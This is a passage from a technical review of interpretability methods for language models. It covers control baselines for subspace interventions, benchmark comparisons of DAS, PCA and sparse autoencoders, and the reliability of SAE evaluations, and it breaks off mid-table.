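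Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in the interim report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that pushing a state in GPT-2 small along a uniformly random direction changed the output much less than pushing it the same distance along a covariance-matched one. They therefore used covariance-matched directions as their control, and found that moving towards another real activation changed the output over a shorter distance than moving along these control directions.

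Lee and Heimersheim (2024) showed in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that this control was also flawed. The earlier experiments moved the original state h towards another state r, along r − h. This adds some of r but also removes some of h, and removing h has a large effect by itself. Lee and Heimersheim replaced r − h with r₁ − r₂, the difference between two states unrelated to h. Real and covariance-matched states then gave almost the same results, although both still had more effect than uniformly random directions. Heimersheim has since noted on the earlier report that he is less confident in its result.

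The choice of control also changed a conclusion about SAEs. Replacing a state with its SAE reconstruction had seemed to have an abnormally large effect on GPT-2's output, because a uniformly random change of the same length had a much smaller effect. The covariance-matched control's effect was generally much closer to the SAE's, though this varied by layer.

Covariance matching can go wrong when a few tokens dominate the variance. In GPT-2, the first principal component accounts for about 97% of the variance, which makes P only about 1.06. If a researcher estimated the covariance from all tokens, most of the control directions would point mainly along that component. It would be better to exclude the outlier tokens from the estimate.

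### A learned subspace against random and unrelated ones

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3-8B infers a task from examples in its prompt. Each prompt gave 12 examples of one relation, such as countries and their capitals. The researchers computed the covariance between the model's states at layer 30, near the output, and the output vectors of the correct answers. The directions that accounted for 98% of this covariance formed a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions out of 4,096.

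They then transplanted the state for one relation into a run on another relation, and counted how often the model's answer followed the transplanted relation:

| Subspace transplanted | Answers that follow the new relation |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Learned | 58.8% |
| Random | 2.3% |
| From an unrelated task | 3.3% |

The gap is large, but these controls match the learned subspace only in rank. A random subspace of rank 73 captures about 1.8% of the squared change, so it was almost certain to fail. The subspace from the unrelated task is a better control because its directions matter for some task, but it may also have changed the state much less than the learned subspace did.

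Two further experiments by Tang and colleagues are more informative. In the first, they corrupted the examples in the prompt, which lowered accuracy from 66.0% to 40.0%, and then transplanted parts of the state from the intact prompt. Transplanting the 73-dimensional subspace restored accuracy to 60.5%, while transplanting the other 4,023 dimensions left it at 40.0%, so the number of dimensions changed cannot explain the result. In the second, they added noise of equal length inside the subspace, outside it and across the whole state. When the noise was about twice as long as the state, accuracy fell to just over 20% with noise inside the subspace, but stayed at about two-thirds with the other two kinds. Using noise of equal length controls for the size of the change, but the result shows only that the model is sensitive to the subspace, not that the subspace carries the relation.

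None of these controls rules out the possibility that the subspace holds the answers themselves. Tang and colleagues built the subspace from the answers' output vectors, at a layer close to the output. A subspace built from an unrelated task's different answers would fail whether the learned subspace represented the relation or just the words to be produced.

### When a random direction already succeeds

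A control does not always score close to zero. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave Qwen2.5-3B short texts in which, for example, a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. They transplanted part of the state at the word "cup" in layer 34 and measured how often the model switched to the painting's colour:

| Subspace | Share of answers that switch |
|---|---|
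| Random direction | 0.583 |
| Mean difference | 0.583 |
| DAS, rank 1 | 0.883 |
| DAS, rank 2 | 0.967 |
| DAS, rank 4 | 1.000 |

The mean difference does no better than the random direction, although without that control it would seem to work more than half the time. Only 0.30 of the learned direction's score of 0.883 is above the control. Steele and colleagues attribute the high control score to the full strength of their edit, which they believe lets the painting's colour leak through any direction. But the comparison has no row without an intervention, so the model might have given some of these answers anyway.

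For a later experiment, they put the control into the score itself. They trained a subspace of rank 8 on one type of text, such as "if things were different", and applied it to others, such as beliefs or memories. Their transfer index is

(success on other types − random success) / (success on the original type − random success)

The index is 0 when the subspace does no better than a random one and 1 when it works as well on other types as on its own type. In Qwen, the subspace succeeded on other types 81% to 85% of the time, and the index averaged 0.73. Steele and colleagues had decided beforehand that 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism.

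They also show why one random draw is not enough. Adding the mean difference to the state, instead of transplanting along it, switched 48% of the answers. Three random directions of the same length switched from 2% to 57%, so a single draw could have made the mean difference look very effective or useless. They then drew 20 random directions and chose the best strength for each from the list used for the mean difference. These switched between 16% and 58% of the answers, with an average of 40%, so the mean difference's 48% was not unusual.

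First-order formulas help explain this spread. Adding a vector of length α along a unit direction d changes the output by about αwᵀd, where w is the output gradient. A random d is as likely to raise the output as to lower it. An ordinary transplant changes the output by about (wᵀd)(dᵀΔ), and both factors are small for a random direction, so the effect varies much less between draws. Steering experiments therefore need more random draws than transplant experiments do.

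DAS trained its direction to make the transplant work, whereas the random directions were not trained. The fact that DAS outperformed them therefore does not show how well it could have done in an untrained network.

### Untrained networks and dead salmons

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

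A researcher who tests a subspace at every layer risks a false positive. If each of 32 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 81%. The researcher can correct for this by running every control through the whole search and comparing the candidate's best layer with each control's best layer.

Correcting for the number of tests is not always enough. In one of the paper's experiments, probes on BERT's states predicted whether a film review was positive much better than chance, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results for the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In another experiment, on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the vectors for the individual words and survives a pass through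 random layers.

The choice of weights to randomise determines what the control tests. In a study of how Pythia-160m represents places, researchers kept the word vectors and randomised only the layers after them. A probe explained about 45% of the variation in geographic coordinates from the word vectors alone, and about 38% after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so the comparison isolates what those layers add to the information in the words.

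Untrained networks are especially useful as controls for methods that search for an effect, because a flexible enough search can succeed even with random weights, as both Geiger and colleagues and Sutter and colleagues found. Arora and colleagues cite a similar result for a variant of DAS, which also had substantial effects when its labels were irrelevant to the task. Untrained networks are less useful as controls for fidelity and necessity tests, because they have no behaviour to preserve or remove.

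With several draws of any control, the dead salmons paper recommends a simple test. If B is the number of draws, then

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (B + 1)

With B control draws, p cannot be lower than 1/(B + 1), even if the candidate beats every control. That minimum is 0.048 for 20 draws and 0.01 for 99. A low p is evidence only that the candidate beats the kind of control the researcher used. The paper calls beating these controls a low bar, because several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour may all do it.

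### Shuffling the labels

Shuffled-label controls keep the trained network and the method but break the link between the inputs and their labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced this control for probes. It compared each probe's performance on the real task with its performance on a second task, whose arbitrary labels could be learned only by memorising them. CausalGym adapts this to interventions, using "dog" and "give" as the arbitrary labels.

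The shuffled data should keep any pattern that could produce a good score for the wrong reason. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when transplanted. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which leaves position as informative as before. All 50 real probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Jiang similarly exchanged whole sequences of labels between inputs. Over ten shuffles, control probes for parity stayed at 50%, while the real probes were almost perfect.

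*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) used shuffled labels to test a subspace. The prompts made a false claim with either high authority ("The grass is definitely purple") or low authority (an unverified rumour that it is purple), then asked for the colour of grass. The models followed the claim more often when its authority was high. Shih and colleagues computed an authority direction from prompts with true claims, as the mean difference between high- and low-authority states. At eight layers, they then swapped the coordinate along this direction between pairs of prompts with false claims.

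Their score is the average effect of the exchange in both directions, divided by the original difference in how often the model followed the claim. In Qwen2.5-7B, the authority direction scored 0.35. The controls were differences between pairs of real states, with the authority direction projected out, and the best of them scored 0.049. The results were less clear in other models. In Llama, the authority direction's score was 2.9 times that of the best control of this kind, but only 1.2 times that of the best direction drawn to match the activations' overall pattern of variance.

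Shih and colleagues then added up to three more directions, the ones along which the high–low differences varied most between prompts, and tested the resulting subspaces in Qwen on facts they had not used before. The score rose from 0.326 with one direction to 0.691 with two, 0.755 with three and 0.836 with four. The added directions clearly had a causal effect, which may mean that the model represents authority in several dimensions.

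The controls did not support this conclusion. For one family of controls, Shih and colleagues assigned the states to false high- and low-authority classes and rebuilt the subspace from these labels. All 99 of these subspaces scored at least as high as the real one at rank 2, and 66 did at rank 4. By the formula above, p is 1.00 at rank 2 and 0.67 at rank 4. Another family kept the original authority direction but replaced the added directions with random mixtures from the same four-dimensional subspace. At rank 2, the real subspace scored below the 95th percentile of these controls.

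Shih and colleagues conclude that the added directions influence the choice between context and memory, but that they have not shown that these directions are specific to authority. The shuffled-label control does not prove that the directions are nonspecific, because about half of the shuffled high–low pairs still contrast a state of truly high authority with one of truly low authority. The method for finding the directions ignores the sign of a difference, so it may have recovered the authority contrast from the shuffled data as well. Fitting the control to prompts that all have the same authority would avoid this problem.

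## Sparse autoencoders, principal components and gradients compared

A candidate subspace can beat every control and still be worse than one that another method would have found. To compare methods, researchers have to run them on the same inputs and sites and score them the same way. One track of MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, does this for causal variables, which are quantities in a hypothesised algorithm, such as the carry in addition. Each method has to find the part of the hidden state that holds the variable.

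### The causal-variable track of MIB

The track has five tasks: multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, school science questions, two-digit addition, the indirect object task and RAVEL's questions about cities. Mueller and colleagues ran them on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and GPT-2 small, though not every model took every task. They left out all inputs that the model answered wrongly.

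For the colour and science questions, the hypothesised algorithm first finds the position of the correct option and then gives the letter printed there. Suppose the correct option is second in the base question, with the letter B, and fourth in the source question, with the letter Z. Transplanting the position should make the model give D, the base question's fourth letter, while transplanting the answer letter should make it give Z. Transplanting the whole state at a given site can't produce both results, so a method has to separate the two variables.

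Most of the methods work in two steps. They first describe the hidden state by a list of entries, which can be its individual neurons (the n numbers themselves), its principal components or the features of a publicly available SAE. They then learn a mask m of zeros and ones that selects which entries to transplant. If f_b and f_s are the entries in the base and source runs, entry i becomes

(1 − m_i) f_b,i + m_i f_s,i

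Training adjusts the mask so that the model gives the answer required by the hypothesised algorithm as often as possible. DAS learns the directions themselves, so it needs no mask.

The table shows interchange accuracy in percent, averaged over all layers, each task's variables, and two models, Gemma and Llama. The addition results are for Llama only, because every method was close to chance on Gemma.

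| Method | Colour questions | Science questions | City attributes | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85.8 | 81.5 | 65.0 | 54 |
| Mask over neurons | 74.8 | 74.8 | 58.7 | 47 |
| Mask over principal components | 56.8 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 37 |
| Mask over SAE features | 65.5 | 63.3 | 55.8 | 38 |
| Whole state | 57.0 | 55.3 | 48.2 | 35 |

DAS did best on every task. PCA and SAE features generally did no better than neurons, which require no training. On the indirect object task, where the score is a squared error and no SAE was tested, PCA and neurons scored almost the same.

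PCA did very poorly on the colour questions, no better than transplanting the whole state. Mueller and colleagues suspect the cause is the small training set, which has about 100 examples. PCA finds at most N − 1 directions of variation in N states, so with a small sample it misses most of the dimensions of a 4,096-dimensional state. The results on the science questions support this explanation. PCA does as well as the neurons on those questions, which have the same format and hypothesised algorithm but more than 2,000 training examples.

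Averaging over layers also hides some good results. For the position variable on Gemma's colour questions, the best single-layer scores are 93% for DAS, 84% for neurons, 81% for PCA, 77% for the whole state and 65% for the SAE. The SAE scores below the whole state, possibly because its reconstruction omits part of the position information.

### How unequal the comparison is

Only DAS learned its directions from the hypothesised algorithm. Mueller and colleagues therefore find its lead unsurprising and treat its score as a target for the unsupervised methods. But the other methods also use supervision, because their masks are trained on the same labels from the algorithm to choose among directions that are already fixed.

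DAS has far more freedom than a neuron mask in how it uses those labels. Gemma's hidden state has 2,304 dimensions, so a mask over its neurons has 2,304 binary entries. A rank-k subspace of an n-dimensional hidden state has k(n − k) adjustable numbers, or about 143,000 for rank 64 in Gemma. DAS's lead over neuron masks could mean that the useful directions combine many neurons, or just that DAS fits the benchmark's own score more closely.

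The addition task suggests that fitting alone does not guarantee a high score. On Gemma, DAS scored 31%, compared with 29% for the whole state, although it had as much freedom to fit the data as on the other tasks. Gemma processes numbers one digit at a time, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that no flat subspace can capture. A control with arbitrary labels would test the role of fitting more directly. In CausalGym, such a control removed much of DAS's advantage.

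Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, separate the effect of correct labels from the effect of training on interventions. Their method trains a subspace as DAS does, but takes its targets from the model. The researcher lists the possible answers to each question, and the method computes how the model divides its probability among them:

q_i = p(answer i) / (sum of p over the listed answers)

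If the model gives the second letter a probability of 0.70 and the other three 0.05 each, then q is about (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06). The method pairs questions at random and trains the subspace so that transplanting it from the source question to the base question makes the model produce the source question's q on the base question. This training does not require the correct answers.

Muratore and Mathis report that their method performs about as well as supervised alignment on MIB when both use the same amount of data and training. The advantage of DAS over masks therefore seems to come from optimising the outcome of interventions rather than from access to correct answers. The method still depends on human knowledge, because someone has to list the answers. For the carry, the list consists of the sums with and without the carry, so writing it requires solving the problem.

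On science questions, the subspace trained without correct answers also followed the model's own answers, including its mistakes, more closely than a subspace trained with correct answers. MIB cannot measure this difference because it excludes questions the model gets wrong.

The comparison between neurons, principal components and SAE features is fairer, because all three use a mask trained on the same labels. The mask has many more SAE features than neurons to choose from, yet SAE features still score lower. Supervision is therefore less likely to explain the SAE's low score than DAS's top score. A different SAE, perhaps one trained on the task's own inputs, might do better.

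### Local regions and other later entries

The methods in the first MIB comparison apply the same directions everywhere. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead divide the hidden states into regions and describe each state as

h ≈ μ_k + W_k z

Here μ_k is the centre of region k, the columns of W_k are a few directions along which its states vary, and z gives a state's coordinates along those directions. The method fits the regions without labels, by finding the mixture of Gaussians that makes the observed states most probable. A mask then selects among the centres and directions, as it does for SAE features.

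These are the scores in percent at each method's best layer, which makes them higher than the averages above:

| Model and task | PCA | SAE | Neurons | Local regions | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 69.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, colour questions | 77.9 | 64.9 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
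| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 78.1 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 63.1 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 60.4 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama, colour questions | 74.3 | 65.6 | 75.0 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

Local regions beat DAS on the continent task in both models, but only by 1.5 and 0.5 points. Shafran and colleagues measured their own method on the benchmark's validation data and copied the other scores from the original MIB paper, so leads this small do not show which method is better. The improvement over PCA and SAEs is more convincing because it appears in all six comparisons on cities and is often large.

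They also repeated the Gemma experiments with a mask that could select only the centres. The scores on city attributes hardly changed, but the score on the colour questions fell from 80% to 39%. A city's continent seems to determine which region its activation falls in, whereas the position of an answer depends on variation within a region. This may be why directions that apply everywhere do worse on continents.

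*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition in which the only team to enter the causal-variable track made significant gains with low-dimensional and non-linear projections. The non-linear gains are difficult to interpret because Sutter and colleagues showed that flexible maps can align an algorithm even with an untrained network. Muratore and Mathis used only linear maps for this reason. A leaderboard that ranks entries by accuracy doesn't account for how flexible each map is.

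### What PCA and gradients each miss

The causal-variable track includes no gradient method. A network small enough to work through by hand shows how gradients differ from PCA. It squares a number x using three hidden neurons,

h = (ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1), ReLU(x − 2))

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output is h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃. It equals x² exactly at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and joins these points with straight lines.

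The output depends only on the hidden state's projection onto the direction (1, 2, 2)/3, about (0.33, 0.67, 0.67). PCA on the four hidden states gives a first component of (0.78, 0.57, 0.26), which explains 95% of the variance but has a cosine of 0.81 with the output direction. The other two components are perpendicular to the first, so neither matches the output direction either. PCA chooses directions by how much the states vary along them, and the first neuron varies most even though it has the smallest output weight.

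The gradient of the output with respect to the hidden state is (1, 2, 2) for every input. PCA on these gradients, without subtracting their mean, therefore finds the true direction as its only component. Gradients of a squared error would give the same result, because each is a multiple of (1, 2, 2).

The last two columns show the output when only one direction keeps its content and the mean state supplies the rest:

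| Input | Hidden state | Output | First principal component kept | Gradient direction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 | 4.6 | 4 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 | 8.6 | 9 |

The gradient direction has perfect fidelity, but transplanting along it can produce an unrealistic state. Suppose we transplant the component along each direction from input 3 into input 1. With the principal component, the state becomes (3.3, 1.7, 0.8), which is close to the source state (3, 2, 1), and the output is 8.2. With the gradient, the output is exactly 9, but the state is (1.9, 1.8, 1.8). No input produces a state like this, because the third neuron reaches 1.8 only when x is 3.8, and the first neuron would then be 3.8.

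The gradient of one output also gives no information about other outputs. If a second output were equal to the third neuron, it would be 0 in the base run, 1 in the source run, 1.8 after the gradient transplant and 0.8 after the principal component transplant. Chormai and colleagues designed their relevance method to combine the strengths of PCA and gradients.

In this network, the gradient is the same at every state. Usually it varies, so estimating an effect from the gradient at one point can give the wrong answer. Suppose an output is ReLU(h − 5), and h is 3 in the base run and 8 in the source run. The gradient at the base state is 0, so the estimated effect is 0, but the output rises from 0 to 3. As h increases from 3 to 8, the gradient is 0 for the first two units and 1 for the other three, so its average is 0.6. Multiplying this average by the change of 5 gives the correct effect, 3.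 Integrated gradients uses this method and approximates the average by computing the gradient at several points between the two states.

MIB's other track, which looks for circuits, uses both single gradients and integrated gradients to estimate how important each connection between model components is. On the indirect object task in Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a single gradient led to circuits with a distance of 0.15 from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is perfect and random circuits score 0.72. Integrated gradients, which average along a path to fix one weakness of single gradients, reduced the distance to 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the variant. But on the harder science questions in Llama, the single gradient was better, at 0.18 compared with 0.22 and 0.37 for the integrated variants.

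### How SAEs split and merge features

An SAE assigns one direction to each feature, but some concepts need several dimensions. In Mistral-7B, the states for the twelve months form a ring in calendar order, and moving a state around the ring changes which month names the model predicts. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) analyses why an SAE tends to break such a concept into many features, a problem known as feature splitting.

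Suppose the states form a circle of radius t and the SAE may use only one feature at a time. If a feature's direction makes an angle α with a state, the best reconstruction from that feature has an error of t sin α. To keep the error below a tenth of t, every state must lie within 5.7° of some feature. Each feature then covers 11.5° of the circle, so the SAE needs 32 features. If it could use two features at once, four features would be enough to rebuild every state exactly, one for each end of the two axes.

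For a concept with d dimensions and a limit of k active features, with k smaller than d, the number of directions needed for an error of at most ε is at least

C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C does not depend on ε. With d = 6 and k = 1, halving the allowed error multiplies this lower bound by 32. With k = 2, it multiplies it by 4.

Allowing more active features does not always solve the problem, because the usual training penalty also favours splitting. A state of length t halfway between two axes needs an activation of 0.71t on each, or 1.41t in total. A feature that points at this state needs an activation of only t, so adding it lowers the penalty even though the two axes can already represent everything it does. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any such in-between direction lowers the best achievable training loss, unless the penalty is too strong. Their proof covers SAEs that penalise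 the total size of the activations, not those that fix the number of active features.

Among 77 features of a Mistral SAE selected for their responses to month names, the 12 largest contributors accounted for only 28% of the group's total activation on month names. A researcher who used one of these features as the candidate subspace would therefore test only a small part of the concept. Removing that feature might change the model's behaviour little, which would make the concept look unnecessary.

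Their alternative is to group the SAE's directions into small subspaces and activate a whole group at a time. In Mistral, a single group preserved the complete ring of months. Removing one such group's subspace lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing control subspaces left it at 84.7% or more. In GPT-2, a classifier that read at most six coordinates identified the specific member of a concept family, such as which weekday or colour, 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the best ordinary SAE.

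The groups reconstruct the activations less accurately than ordinary SAEs do. They recover 98.7% of the loss relative to zeroing the activations, compared with 99.6% or 99.7% for the ordinary SAEs, so the share they fail to recover is three to four times as large.

An SAE can also merge concepts that the model represents separately. Suppose later layers use colour and shape separately, and the inputs show red or blue squares and circles. An SAE with one feature for each of the four combinations needs only one active feature per input, while an SAE with separate colour and shape features needs two. Training for sparsity therefore pushes the SAE towards features for the combinations.

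If an SAE has one feature for each combination of colour and shape, a mask over its features cannot transplant colour alone. Suppose the base is a blue square and the source is a red circle. The two runs differ only in the features for those two objects, so the mask can remove the blue square, add the red circle or do both, but it cannot produce a red square. If real SAEs merge attributes in this way, that would contribute to their low scores on tests that require changing one attribute without changing others.

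### SAEs with random parts

Good scores would support SAEs more strongly if only a trained SAE could achieve them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests this by comparing ordinary SAEs with partly random versions. One version has a frozen decoder, so every feature keeps its random direction. Another has a frozen encoder, so the inputs that activate a feature depend largely on random weights. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

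The headline figures put the partly random SAEs close to the fully trained ones:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

To test whether a feature is interpretable, one language model describes it from examples, and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. Sparse probing measures how well a single feature can predict a concept, such as the language of a text.

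The soft-frozen SAEs are less random than their name suggests and can learn a good deal, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37°. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given target, but turning it 37° towards the target raises this to about 0.6.

The fully frozen versions are a stricter test, and they scored lower, with reconstruction scores of 0.58 and 0.60. In causal editing, the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE. If doing nothing scores about 0.5, as it roughly does in the original RAVEL, random directions still achieve a third to a half of the trained SAE's gain. This is probably because the test trains a mask to choose among more than 70,000 features. With so many directions, and labels to guide the choice, training can find a useful combination even if no individual feature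 represents anything. The same could happen with MIB's masks.

The paper also tests four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, giving each SAE the right number of features and the right sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, that design recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none. SAEs can therefore find the true features under favourable conditions, but the variance they explain doesn't show whether they have. The paper presents its results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of SAEs in general.

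### Whether the SAE benchmarks are reliable

The gaps between trained and partly random SAEs are small enough that noise in the benchmarks matters. Chanin used repeated runs on a single SAE to calculate how far apart two *SAEBench* scores must be to count as different. The threshold is 0.035 for sparse probing with one feature, 0.016 for interpretability and 0.004 for RAVEL's combined score. The gap of 0.03 in sparse probing could therefore be noise, while the gap in interpretability is probably real. The thresholds do not account for variation between SAEs trained from different random starting points.

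A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features and compared their benchmark scores with how well they had recovered those features. Sparse probing tracked recovery reasonably well. Two other tests, which remove selected SAE features and measure the effect on probes, failed. Spurious correlation removal, which checks whether a biased probe loses its bias, gave a perfect SAE built from the true features a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether the removal damages only the intended probe. At its standard setting, its score was unrelated to how closely the SAE's directions matched the true features.

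Both tests also produced falling scores as real SAEs trained for longer, at least when they removed 500 features. Chanin recommends against using either.

The remaining tests have trouble separating similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The others were RAVEL's combined score and two versions of a probing test that uses 113 datasets instead of the usual five.

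This probing test was the most reliable in the study, but it measures only whether a concept can be decoded from SAE features, not whether the model uses those features. RAVEL is the test most relevant to causal explanations because it intervenes on the model, and its scores are repeatable. However, its validity remains open. Chanin could not check it against known features because the artificial activations had no language model behind them whose answers could change.

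### What SAEs offer when there are no labels

MIB gives every method a named variable and labelled pairs of inputs, which removes the main reason for using an SAE. DAS can test only a variable that someone has already thought of, whereas an SAE needs only activations from ordinary text, and its features can suggest new hypotheses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* acknowledges that early SAEs found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology. In GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi found a single group that responds to days, months, years and seasons and keeps them in separate areas, although they had not trained it on any of these categories.

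PCA and local regions need no labels either. PCA gives at most n components, and each usually mixes many concepts. An SAE offers tens of thousands of features, which are easier to describe because each is active on few inputs. Local regions may be easier still. Shafran and colleagues found that, in a typical state, interpretable parts made up 96% of the decomposition into a centre and an offset, measured by length, but only 29% of the decomposition into SAE features. The comparison is not entirely even, because human annotators judged the offsets and a language model judged the SAE features.

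An SAE feature that is easy to describe can suggest a concept, but the suggestion still needs testing. Even with a frozen random encoder, about 30% of SAE features had interpretability scores above 0.7. To test the suggestion, a researcher can build pairs of inputs that differ in the proposed concept, derive a direction from them by another method, and check whether it passes the same intervention tests as the SAE feature. The absence of a feature is weaker evidence, because the experiments on artificial activations showed that an SAE can miss most of the rarer features. A concept may therefore be missing from the SAE's dictionary even though the model represents it.

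## A study that applies all four tests

Most of the studies so far apply one or two of the four tests to a subspace. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (July 2026) applies all four to a 64-dimensional subspace in each of two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B. Its hypothesis is that a model summarises what it has read in a compact internal state that many later computations share, much as many programs can call the same software interface (an API). The researchers also ask whether any low-dimensional subspace, or any subspace aligned with the output, would do as well.

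### Storing the state before choosing the question

A subspace trained on the answer to one question may hold only that answer. The researchers therefore store the hidden state after the model has read a description, before choosing an operation to perform on it. Each description covers relations between objects, the memory of a small program, or a set of premises and rules. The operations include looking something up, comparing two things, executing a step and combining several steps. For each of the three kinds of description, the researchers use 16 operations for training and hold back four for testing.

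Suppose that register A of a program holds 3 in two different states, while register B holds 5 in one state and 8 in the other. If told to read A, the model should answer 3 in both states. If told to copy B into A and then read A, it should answer 5 in one and 8 in the other. A subspace that held only the current value of A would account for the first pair of answers but not the second. The data include many such pairs of states, along with pairs that describe the same state in different words and should lead to the same responses.

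For a stored state h and an operation k, let σ_k(h) be the model's probability distribution over its possible responses. To measure fidelity, the researchers compress h to 64 numbers, rebuild a state ĥ from them and calculate

D(h, ĥ) = average over k of JS(σ_k(h), σ_k(ĥ))

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions p and q with their average m:

JS(p, q) = ½KL(p‖m) + ½KL(q‖m)

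It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when they do not overlap. This is a broader fidelity test than most, because the compressed state has to preserve the responses to many operations.

### Fidelity in four competing designs

The researchers compare four ways a model might organise this information. The Shared design uses one 64-dimensional code for every operation. The Local design has a separate code for each type of operation, the Mixture design switches between several codes, and the Distributed design spreads the information over sixteen components.

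The study chooses between the designs by description length, the number of nats (units of information) needed to encode the model's responses. It divides the data into 20 blocks, trains each design on the earlier blocks, and measures how well the design predicts the next block. It also penalises each design for its complexity. A design does well if training on some operations helps it predict others.

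| Design | Description length, Qwen | Divergence D, Qwen | Description length, Llama | Divergence D, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1.292 | 0.341 | 1.187 | 0.328 |
| Local | 1.508 | 0.343 | 1.481 | 0.331 |
| Mixture | 1.672 | 0.349 | 1.594 | 0.336 |
| Distributed | 1.981 | 0.352 | 1.863 | 0.339 |

Shared has the shortest description in both models, but all four designs have nearly the same fidelity, so the study claims that Shared is more economical, not that it predicts better. The study also reports that Shared's fidelity is statistically equivalent to that of the other designs, within a margin of 0.02. That margin is almost twice the difference between the best and worst designs in the table, so the test could hardly have distinguished them.

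The divergences are large. If D is in nats, as the description lengths are, 0.34 is about the divergence between giving an answer 89% probability and giving it 11%. To judge how much of the behaviour the 64 dimensions preserve, we would need to know D for a state with nothing kept, which comparing the four designs doesn't tell us. The figures for the hardest family disagree. A table gives Shared's worst divergence on Qwen as 0.358, with an interval of 0.341 to 0.372, while a plot puts the premises-and-rules family at about 0.395.

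The description lengths are hard to check too. The listed penalty is 0.02 per dimension and 0.05 per gate, but it can't be on the same scale as the totals, because the 64 dimensions would then add 1.28 nats to every design, more than Shared's total on Llama. On that scale, Distributed's sixteen gates would add 0.8 nats, more than its deficit of 0.689 on Qwen. Since the scales differ, we can't tell how much of Distributed's deficit comes from the penalty.

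The comparison between Shared and Local avoids this problem because neither has gates. However, the study lists both at about 98,000 parameters on Qwen, the size of one linear map from 1,536 dimensions to 64. Local is listed as having six separate maps of that size, which would need about 590,000. The confidence intervals come from resampling three task families, which allows only ten different combinations, however many resamples are drawn.

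### Scoring a transplant in three ways

For the transplantation and locality tests, the researchers copy the 64-dimensional code from a donor run into a base run and leave the rest of the base state unchanged. They match the two runs for difficulty, output length and the role the state plays in the task.

Suppose the base text places Anna to the left of Ben and Ben to the left of Cara, while the source text places Dov to the right of Eli and Eli to the right of Fay. The next operation asks where Anna is in relation to Cara. After a successful transplant the model should answer "right", as the source relation requires, but still talk about Anna and Cara. The study scores three things:

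- Target correctness is the share of transplants that produce the source's relation or result.
- Locality is the share of other outputs that stay as they were in the base run.
- Donor copying is the share of outputs that contain source content the task did not call for, such as Dov's name. The study reports 1 minus this share, so that higher is better.

The composite score is the average of the three.

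| Design | Target correctness | Locality | 1 − donor copying | Printed composite | Average of the printed parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.880 |
| Local | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.710 |
| Mixture | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.650 |
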